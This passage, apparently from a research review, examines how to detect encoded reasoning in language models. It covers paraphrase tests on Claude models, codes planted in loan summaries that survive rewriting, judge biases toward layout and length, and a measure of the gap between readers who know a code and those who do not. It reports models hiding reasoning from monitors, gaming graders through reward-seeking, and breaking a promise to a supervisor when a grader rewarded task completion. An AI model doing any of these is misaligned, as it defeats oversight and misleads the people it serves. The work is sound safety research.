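Anthropic has repeated the experiment on much stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report released with the model in February, describes one repeat. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes another, from April.

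| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning texts | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | Claude Sonnet 4, same new instructions |
| Maths test | MATH | AIME 2025 | Internal benchmark |
| Answers | 1,500 in total | 16 per question | 16 per question |

In both repeats the two copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concludes that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning text in maths is "likely human-understandable", and draws the same conclusion about Mythos Preview. The new paraphraser instructions improve the test, because the original paraphraser often copied large chunks of text unchanged, and any code in them would have survived.

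The test on Opus 4.6 was probably less sensitive than the one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AIME 2025, a hard American school math competition, has only 30 questions, so 16 attempts at each give 480 answers per copy. If accuracy was again near 80% and the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two copies is about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the gap Roger said would worry him.

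Both repeats used reasoning text from versions earlier than the finished models, because the test takes a lot of computing. Those versions had already been through most of their reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, if at all, and that the final models would give similar results.

According to Anwar and colleagues, as of April 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had published a test meant to rule out encoded reasoning. They also think the test is poor.

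### Codes that survived the paraphraser

Anwar and colleagues' objection starts with the paraphraser, which has to destroy any code while keeping all the legitimate content. They planted codes of their own to test whether a paraphraser could do both. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both to summarise loan applications in a way that secretly showed whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to accept or reject an application after reading only the summary. In this artificial data, nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances indicated the correct decision only about 70% of the time. A model that did much better than 70% must therefore have been reading the code.

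They tried six codes, and the model made the right decision every time with each code before any paraphrasing. One paraphraser used instructions adapted from Roger's. The other was instructed to disrupt every feature that could hide information, including layout, vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions after each kind of paraphrasing.

| Feature that carried the code | Roger's instructions, adapted | Aggressive instructions |
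|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| List style | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two similar words | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary discussed | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% |

A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time, so the adapted instructions fully removed only one code out of six. If a destroyed code leaves the model guessing, a score of 96% means that about 8% of the summaries had lost the code in their list style, well short of the 20% in Roger's estimate. None of the summaries had lost the code in their headings. A model that used such a code could show no gap at all, and multiplying a gap of zero by five, or by any other number, gives no useful limit.

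The 38% is odd because it is worse than guessing. The rewriting evidently reversed the signal more often than it preserved it, so a reader who knew this could do the opposite of what the code seemed to indicate and be right 62% of the time.

In the last two rows the code is part of what the summary says, so no faithful paraphrase could remove it.

The aggressive instructions also damaged the content. In a sample of 600 summaries, 16% lost or changed something that mattered to the decision, compared with 3% under the milder instructions. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Anwar and colleagues also paraphrased summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model trained on ordinary summaries. The model's accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because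 vague wording tended to hide high expenses and other warning signs.

These results show that a paraphraser can miss simple codes, but they don't show how often Anthropic's did. Anwar and colleagues tested only the paraphrasing step, not retraining on the paraphrases. Their paraphraser was a different model used on a different kind of text, and its milder instructions came from Roger's original prompt, not the improved one Anthropic used in 2026. They taught the codes with clear examples, whereas codes that emerged from reinforcement learning might be messier and easier to break. Maths also leaves less room than a loan summary for hiding information in the choice of content, although a model could still convey some through which method it tried first.

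Anthropic's paraphrasers have all been Claude models, so they might recognise a code used by another Claude model and preserve it. Roger thought this very unlikely for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but had great difficulty getting it to agree to paraphrase long texts.

### When retraining gives the wrong answer

Even a perfect paraphraser wouldn't make the test conclusive. Anwar and colleagues point out that the base model might be unable to learn a code from the original texts. Both copies would then lack the code and get similar scores, even if the model that wrote the texts had used it. About 10,000 examples may not be enough to learn a code. In the 2023 sycophancy experiment, the model did not use even a simple code accurately after two of the six training runs.

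One check would be to compare the copy trained on the original texts with the model that wrote them. If the copy is just as good at maths, it can't be missing much. If it is clearly worse, it may have failed to learn a code in the texts, though a more ordinary explanation is that the original model had reinforcement learning on far more problems.

Roger describes a subtler case, in which a code might have helped the model find good methods during reinforcement learning that it later wrote out in plain words. The paraphrases would then pass on the methods without the code, and the copy trained on them would do well, so the test would miss the code. He thinks this would be surprising, because the code would have to be useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards. Even then, the test would correctly show that the model no longer needed the code to solve these problems.

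A large gap would be hard to interpret too, because the paraphraser might have dropped a step that the solution needed or written in a style that was hard for the base model to imitate. The chunked paraphrases produced a slightly larger gap, but it is unclear whether broken codes contributed to it.

For these reasons, Anwar and colleagues would rather measure directly whether a text helps a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't. Anthropic's results are still useful, though. Before the experiment, it was possible that models would move much of their reasoning into a compact code, because English is an inefficient way to write out a calculation. Such a code would probably depend on many fine details of wording and layout, and much of that detail should have been lost when another model rewrote the text. The two copies would then have had very different results. The experiment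 is therefore good evidence against a code that carries much of the reasoning, but poor evidence against a very small hidden signal, such as a single bit encoded in the capitalization of a heading.

### Beyond mathematics

All three tests used maths problems. Roger chose maths because reasoning text helps a lot there, so a gap would have plenty of room to appear. He also expected developers to do a lot of reinforcement learning on maths and programming, so a code that arose because English is inefficient would be fairly likely to show up there. However, the texts he used came from a model that was allowed to write at length, and he agreed that it would be interesting to repeat the test where the model had to be brief.

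Penalising the content of a model's reasoning during training gives the model more incentive to hide that reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that a technical error gave the programs that calculate rewards access to the reasoning text in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved using a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6, whose system card had put the share of such episodes at under 0.01%. Most of this accidental pressure therefore fell on kinds of work that the paraphrase test didn't cover. Anthropic doesn't know whether it significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons.

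The same document uses the maths result as part of a broader safety argument. Under this argument, if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning text, the text probably isn't helping the model reason about it. Any such reasoning has to happen in the network's internal computation, which limits the number of steps. A model should therefore be worse at doing a complicated task secretly than openly. Anthropic specifies that the paraphrase test supports this "in this domain", meaning maths. Extending it to sabotage or deception requires an assumption that the test doesn't cover.

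A model can also simply leave something out of its reasoning text, which requires no code. In one evaluation, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning text 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. A model might also give an acceptable reason for something it was going to do anyway. Paraphrasing would preserve that reason and reveal nothing about the real one.

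Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section on how well people and other models can monitor the reasoning text, but lists none on encoded content. One of the monitoring tests uses maths and physics questions that have only a few known solutions. When a model gets the answer right, a judge checks whether the reasoning text mentions the theorem the solution depends on. Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models. This test can catch a missing step, which the paraphrase test can't, but it would miss a code in reasoning text that also contains a complete and readable solution.

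For the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 30% of the time. Mythos Preview, which had shown no sign of a code in the April maths test, succeeded 78% of the time. A model would probably need this kind of control to adopt a code on purpose, but it wouldn't need it to pick one up gradually in training.

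## Rewriting answers to see whether form or meaning won approval

Anthropic's retraining tests looked for a code that a model might read back from its own reasoning text. Form can affect a judge's scores without any such code, because the judge may favor long answers, tidy layout or stock phrases even when they are no more useful to the user. The paraphrase test can measure this effect by changing an answer's form and having the judge score it again.

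### Judges in training and in rankings

Developers use judges to train and compare models. In training, a judge scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. The judge may be a person, a general-purpose language model with scoring instructions, or a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by human votes. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 it has also used reward models based on millions of those votes to rank models. If voters favour a certain layout, the reward models could easily have learned to give it higher scores.

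### The same content in a different layout

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between a judge's scores for two answers that differ only in surface features irrelevant to their meaning. To create such pairs, a language model rewrites an answer, for example by adding a few transitional phrases. Another rewrite inserts a plausible academic citation, which is less clearly a surface change because a citation implies that there is evidence for a claim.

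Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Soumik also tested pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The table shows how often each judge picked the markdown or longer answer, minus how often it picked the other one. A score of +1 would mean always choosing the markdown or longer answer.

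| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The model judges might have been right to prefer markdown if it made the answers easier to read. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few human judgments, the 57% has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points, so the difference from the human rate is convincing for the judges near 97% but not for one at 73%.

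Making the judges reason step by step before deciding reduced the preference for markdown, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

All five judges date from 2024 or 2025. A more recent paper, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive versions of the MiniMax M2 model. Answer length and order affected the stronger judges less, but neither bias disappeared. Upgrading also did not reliably produce a better judge. Among the steps from one model to the next, only the one from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the second smallest gave a robust improvement.

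### Telling a preference from noise

A judge may score the same answer differently on different occasions, so a change in score after rewriting means little until the experimenter knows how much scores vary without rewriting. The variation can be large. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked language models to decide hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from sampling.

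Suppose a judge marks answers out of 10, and its scores for a single answer have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The experimenter has it score three versions of an answer 16 times each:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original, with a numbered list | 8.1 |
| Reworded, numbered list kept | 7.9 |
| Reworded as plain paragraphs | 7.3 |

Each average has a standard error of 0.8/√16, or 0.2 points, so the difference between two averages has a 95% margin of error of 0.55 points. The drop of 0.2 from rewording is well within that margin. The further drop of 0.6 from removing the list is just outside it, so the judge probably favoured the list. If the judge had scored each version only once, the margin would have been 2.2 points, and both drops would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

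The middle version matters because paraphrasing alone can lower quality, as it did for open-ended answers in the 2023 benchmark. Without that version, a reader would attribute the whole 0.8-point difference between the original and the plain paragraphs to layout.

By scoring the same answer repeatedly, the experimenter learns only how the judge treats that answer. Testing many answers is a better way to learn whether the judge favours numbered lists in general. If the drop in score varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, testing 100 answers gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the average drop.

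Averaging repeated scores removes random variation but leaves any consistent bias. This suits the test, because the experimenter wants to measure that bias. It is a drawback for someone who wants a fair verdict, and Yang and colleagues found that polling the same judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated.

The judge should score each version without seeing any earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that real systems often leave a previous score in the text given to the judge, where it could influence the next one. The experimenter should also score all the versions in the same period, because a model can change while its name stays the same. In one test of applying written rules in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. An experimenter who scored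 the originals in March and the rewrites in April could have mistaken a change like that for an effect of the rewriting, or missed a real effect because of it.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

Nobody can easily rewrite millions of answers and ask the same people to vote again. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes a statistical alternative that uses the existing votes. The usual ranking gives each model a quality score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends on the difference between their scores. LMSYS added a term for differences in style:

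chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + s·d))

Here q_A and q_B are the quality scores of the two models, d is the difference in a style feature, such as length, and s is how much that feature affects votes. A regression finds the values of q and s that best fit all the votes. With several features, each has its own s and d.

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A 20-token difference therefore comes to about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that their effects are comparable.

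Length had by far the largest effect, with an s of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If models A and B are equally good but A's answer is longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, the formula gives A a 56% chance of winning, an advantage that the ordinary ranking would count as quality.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

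The regression can correct only for features that somebody has decided to count. When Arena later added tone and the number of emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena went back to the unadjusted method as the default for its search ranking. In May 2026 it corrected for two more biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

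A harder problem is that the votes come from ordinary use, not from an experiment. Longer answers may win partly because they are better, for instance by explaining the reasoning behind a solution. The regression can't separate that benefit from a liking for length, so it may penalise a model for being thorough. The features also overlap. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Rewriting avoids these problems if it changes only the form. It can also show whether form affected the verdict on a particular answer, whereas the regression gives only an average effect.

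### When the answer has no content at all

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case after a training run went wrong. The model they were training had stopped solving problems and was writing only short stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The judge was marking these correct, even though it had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it.

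They then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content to questions from five collections. The answers included a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, and a good judge would reject all of them. The table shows the average approval rate and the highest rate for any one of these answers on any collection.

| Judge | Average approval | Highest approval |
|---|---|---|
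| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The highest rate matters more than the 12% average because a model in training can learn to use whichever phrase works best.

These answers had no meaning, so something else must have won approval, but not necessarily their form. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average approval on the MATH problems from 78.7% to 2.8%. The judge may have solved the problem itself, matched its own solution to the reference, and approved whatever answer it was given. Removing the question helped much less on a collection of more open-ended questions, where approval fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to assess an answer.

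To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually contained no real work. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary marked answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. A judge trained on those alone had an average approval rate of 1.1%, but its highest rate was 11.5%, which the added sentences reduced to 2.9%. The added sentences hardly affected normal marking. Agreement with human markers was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

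Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority verdict of five attempts was not a reliable fix. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average approval from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Newer models have since replaced the judges in these tests, so the rates may not apply to current judges. A developer can check by giving a new judge some empty answers before using it in training.

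### Which reader the model is trying to please

A judge's preferences can shape a model's habits even if the model has no notion of a judge. A model might also work out what the judge rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and describe a way to measure it. They give the example of a partly trained model that was asked for a random odd number. It answered 4 when a stray block of data next to the request indicated that an automatic judge would reward even numbers.

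Usually the grader and the user want the same thing, so a model that serves either one behaves the same way. Højmark and colleagues therefore made their wishes conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law.
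2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies then wrote programs, and the experimenters counted how often each copy used a given style.

The measure is the rate at which a style appears when the grader prefers it, minus the rate when the other party prefers it. If a model used single quotation marks in 70% of programs when it believed the grader liked them, and in 30% when it believed the users liked them and the grader didn't, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the users' preference more often would have a negative gap. Choosing single or double quotation marks in Python doesn't change what a program does, so this is a content-free pattern that depends on who the model thinks prefers it.

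The experimenters applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader, whichever party it was set against. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later models were not simply more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on only some of the tasks.

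The same method worked for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

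The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, the measure did show a difference where the experimenters expected one. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests.

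If a model chooses quotation marks to suit the grader, swapping them changes the grader's score but leaves the user with the same working program. Rewriting can therefore show which reader benefits from the form. It can't show why the model chose that form, since a model that had picked up a habit from high-scoring answers would give the same result. Testing the model's reason requires changing what it believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

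### When the judge is right to care about form

Layout and tone can be valuable to readers, so a lower score after rewriting doesn't prove that the original's form misled the judge. Someone repairing a bicycle can find their place more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph. Length can help too. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

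Tone is harder to assess. In Arena's votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Some voters may have responded to flattery, while others may have found a friendly explanation easier to follow. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who had asked the model to make fun of them. A neutral paraphrase would have served those users worse.

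The best way to settle the question is to measure something other than approval. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so they are a poor substitute for those measures. For the repair instructions, an experimenter could give the numbered version to one group of people and the paragraph version to another, then compare how many bicycles each group fixed and how long they took. The judge's higher score for the numbered list would be justified if the list led to more successful repairs. If both groups did equally well, the list was winning approval without improving the repairs.

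## The steganographic gap: comparing readers who do and do not know the code

One way to judge a text is by what its readers can do with it. For example, we can judge a bicycle repair manual by how many bicycles its readers manage to fix. This approach can also reveal a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues use it to measure the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than a comparable reader who does not.

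The steganographic gap compares readers who do and do not know the code on the same text, whereas the paraphrase test gives the same reader a reworded text. A bad paraphrase therefore can't distort the gap. Older detection methods also need a collection of texts known to contain nothing hidden, which this measure does not require.

The receiver is the reader who knows the code. The outsider ("sentinel" in the paper) is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. When the text is a model's reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote it.

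### Usable information

Encrypting a letter does not reduce its information in the usual mathematical sense, because anyone with the key can restore the original. But a reader without the key cannot use it. *A theory of usable information under computational constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) accounts for this by measuring information relative to what a particular kind of reader can do with it. By that standard, a French text contains no usable information for someone who reads only English, and translating it into English adds usable information without adding any facts.

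Xu and colleagues scored readers on the probabilities they gave to each possible answer. Those probabilities are hard to compare between language models, so Anwar and colleagues let the auditor choose any score, such as the share of questions a reader gets right. The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose an audit question with a known answer, such as the solution to a maths problem.
2. Have the reader answer it without seeing the text.
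3. Have the reader answer it again with the text.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.

The result is the reader's gain, written I:

I = best average score with the text − best average score without it

If the text makes a reader's answers worse, its gain counts as zero, because a sensible reader could have ignored the text. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the outsider's:

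gap = I_rec − I_sen

The size of this number depends on the score and on how much help the text gives anyone. Dividing by the receiver's gain makes different tests easier to compare:

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

In one of the paper's experiments, a text raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points, and the outsider's by 0.37. The gap is 0.15 and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29, so the outsider missed 29% of the receiver's gain. A normalised gap of 0 means that both readers gained equally, and 1 means that the outsider gained nothing. It is negative if the outsider gained more, and undefined if the receiver gained nothing.

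In most of the experiments, both readers had to answer without reasoning first. A reader allowed to reason might solve the problem unaided, and then even a very helpful text would produce no gain.

### Text enciphered by degrees

Current models have only a slight ability to hide their reasoning, so the experimenters had to supply the codes. They began with a case in which they controlled exactly how much the outsider could read. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, wrote out its working for school maths problems from GSM8K and for harder multiple-choice questions in maths, business, chemistry and physics from MMLU-Pro. The receiver always saw the original working. The outsider, a second copy of the same model, saw a version in which a simple letter cipher had scrambled some of the words.

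On GSM8K, the receiver answered 32% of questions correctly without the working and 91% with it, a gain of about 0.59. On MMLU-Pro its gain was about 0.27. The table shows the outsider's gain and the resulting normalised gap.

| Words enciphered | GSM8K: outsider's gain | GSM8K: normalised gap | MMLU-Pro: outsider's gain | MMLU-Pro: normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
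| 30% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The gap rises steadily from about 0 to 1. The two readers were copies of one model and differed only in what they saw, so any other result would have meant that something was wrong with the measure. The experiment calibrates the measure but doesn't provide evidence about whether a model could learn to hide anything.

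With 30% of the words scrambled, the reader who did not know the code still got most of the benefit on GSM8K. Much of the text was still readable, and maths solutions often repeat their results.

### Models that reason in codewords

The next experiment used models that wrote in code themselves. In each problem, the model had to work out which side a coin landed on in the last of up to eight flips, given only whether each flip matched the one before. The experimenters trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. One copy reasoned in ordinary words. The prompts for the other two told them to use codewords for heads and tails, and training penalised them for using the ordinary words. The second copy had one codeword for each side, and the third had two.

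The experimenters then had one copy read another's working. Guessing would be right half the time, so a gain of about 0.5 means the reader got nearly every answer right.

| Receiver | Outsider | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When the same copy played both parts, the gap was about zero.

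The outsider faced two unfamiliar codewords in each of the last two rows, but the gap was much smaller in the second row than in the third. Knowing half the code seems to have helped with the other half. The working recorded whether each flip matched the previous one, so if an unfamiliar codeword came after a familiar one and the two flips matched, both words had to mean the same side. An outsider that knew no codewords had no familiar word to compare the others with. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to measure what an outsider can extract, because the number of codewords the outsider doesn't know is a poor guide.

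An outsider can also break a code by reasoning about it. In another test on the copy with two codewords, the experimenters let the outsider reason before it answered. Whenever it was about to stop, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue until it had used a set number of tokens. The gap shrank as they raised that number, both for an outsider with 14 billion parameters and for one with 3 billion.

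More time could also have let the outsider solve the coin puzzle from scratch, which would shrink the gap without any decoding. The experimenters instructed it not to and checked separately whether it stated the codewords' meanings in its reasoning. It stated them more often when it had more time, so at least part of the improvement probably came from breaking the code.

The size of the gap therefore depends on how hard the outsider tries. The 0.70 in the table is for a reader who had to answer at once. A human or model monitor with more time to study the text might find the same code easy to read. A test meant to measure the gap for a real monitor should give the outsider as much time as that monitor would have.

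### One text, two audit questions

Whether a text counts as hiding something also depends on what the auditor asks. The letter cipher scrambled words but left digits alone, so in the first experiment the experimenters had to spell out every number before applying the cipher. In another experiment, they left the numbers as digits and gave about half of the texts an extra sentence in which the model mentioned that someone was evaluating it.

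The readers then answered two questions about each text: what the solution to the problem is, and whether the text mentions an evaluation. The table gives the normalised gap when every word is enciphered.

| Audit question | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What is the solution? | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Does the text mention an evaluation? | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The outsider could pick the solution out of the numbers, even though the surrounding text looked like gibberish. Mathematically, such a text hides almost nothing, though a person would probably call it encoded. On GSM8K, the outsider was right about the evaluation 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the receiver was right 95% of the time.

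An auditor who asked only about the maths would have concluded that the text hid nothing. Any test that uses the model's ordinary task as its audit question could fail in the same way, because a model could write clear solutions and still pass along unrelated information, such as whether it thinks a person is watching.

### Translating a code instead of erasing it

There are two ways to close a steganographic gap, lowering the receiver's gain and raising the outsider's. Roger and Greenblatt wanted their paraphraser to lower the receiver's gain by destroying the code. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to raise the outsider's gain by putting the hidden content into plain words.

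The researchers had another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct paraphrase the reasoning of the model that used four codewords. They told it that the text might contain codewords and asked it to remove them while keeping the reasoning intact. After each rewrite, the receiver and an outsider who knew no codewords both tried to answer the coin question. The researchers trained the paraphraser with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the two readers gained similar amounts from the rewrite and penalising it when the receiver got a question wrong that it had got right with the original. Without the penalty, the paraphraser could have closed the gap by writing nonsense, since neither reader would have gained anything from it.

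For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser with the penalty but without the reward for closing the gap.

| Text | Receiver's gain | Outsider's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.512 | 0.035 | 0.931 |
| Rewritten by the comparison paraphraser | 0.512 | 0.045 | 0.912 |
| Rewritten by the gap-trained paraphraser | 0.511 | 0.480 | 0.061 |

The gap nearly disappeared, almost entirely because the outsider did better. In sample rewrites, the comparison paraphraser copied the codewords line by line, which kept the receiver's answers correct and so avoided the penalty. The gap-trained paraphraser replaced the codewords with "heads" and "tails", which the outsider could understand.

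Translating a code is better for oversight than erasing it, because overseers learn what the model was reasoning about. The model can also still use that reasoning. But translation is the wrong defence when the danger is that the receiver will get the message. If one model sends another a hidden instruction to ignore a safety rule, the translation still delivers it, so someone has to read the translation and intervene before the second model acts on it.

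The evidence is also narrow. The paraphraser learned a single code of four words, on a puzzle with two possible answers. Training it required access to the receiver, to check that the receiver's answers stayed the same, and problems with known solutions. A developer who suspected that a real model was using a code would have the model, and for maths or programming would have the solutions too. But no one has tested whether the paraphraser could then learn a code that nobody had described, in long and varied text.

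### A biased summary with no secret code

The loan summaries in the earlier test of paraphrasers are adapted from an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). *MONA* studies multi-step reward hacking, in which a model uses one step of a task to set up an undeserved reward at a later step. In the loan task, including the applicant's nationality in the summary helps the model earn more reward for its later decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also shapes how the model writes the summary.

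MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that removes this connection. It rewards each step separately, based on an overseer's judgement of whether that step is good, so the model gets no reward for writing a summary that makes the later decision easier. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led to multi-step reward hacking in all their test settings, and that MONA prevented it in each.

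Anwar and colleagues built their own version of the loan task to measure the steganographic gap for a signal that anyone could read. The correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write unfavourable summaries of English applicants and favourable ones of Welsh applicants, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model hadn't learned to do this by itself, so they first rewarded it directly for the right tone for 1,000 training steps. After further training on the loan task, it made the correct decision about 90% of the time.

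The trained model was the receiver, and the outsider was the original model without this training. Both saw the application with the nationality removed, and then the summary. The table shows how often each was right after reading the summary.

| Audit question | Receiver | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| What is the applicant's nationality? | 44% | 46% |
| What is the loan decision? | 88% | 88% |

On the loan decision, the receiver gained 0.11. The normalised gap was −1.00, so the outsider gained twice as much, about 0.22. The outsider could infer rejection from a negative summary without knowing the code, so it reached the same score as the receiver despite starting lower.

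Neither reader could tell the applicant's nationality, so both gains were zero. The model had learned to write differently about English and Welsh applicants, but when it read a summary, it couldn't infer the nationality from the tone.

By this measure, the summaries contained no hidden message, but they were still bad summaries. An English applicant who earned more than enough to repay the loan would get a discouraging write-up, and a loan officer who relied on it would be misled into turning the applicant down, despite understanding every word. The steganographic gap measures whether some readers get more out of a text than others, so it can't detect a text that misleads all of them equally. Here it would be simpler and more effective to change only the nationality on an application and see whether the summary changes.

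According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in Farquhar and colleagues' original experiment also used tone at first, but after much more training it switched to a private code that did produce a positive gap. In Anwar and colleagues' own experiment, training became unstable before reaching that stage. A model whose text hides nothing early in training may therefore still hide information later.

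### What counts as open

The line between an open signal and a hidden one is less clear than this example suggests. One of the six codes that Anwar and colleagues planted in loan summaries to test paraphrasers also used tone. The summary interpreted the applicant's education and job either favourably or unfavourably. This time there was a clear gap between readers who knew the code and those who did not.

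The table shows the gap for all six codes, in percentage points of accuracy, before and after paraphrasing. The outsider was a model trained to make decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries.

| Feature that carried the code | Original | Roger's instructions, adapted | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| List style | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Choice between two similar words | 28 | 12 | −32 |
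| Active or passive sentences | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Which risks the summary discussed | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

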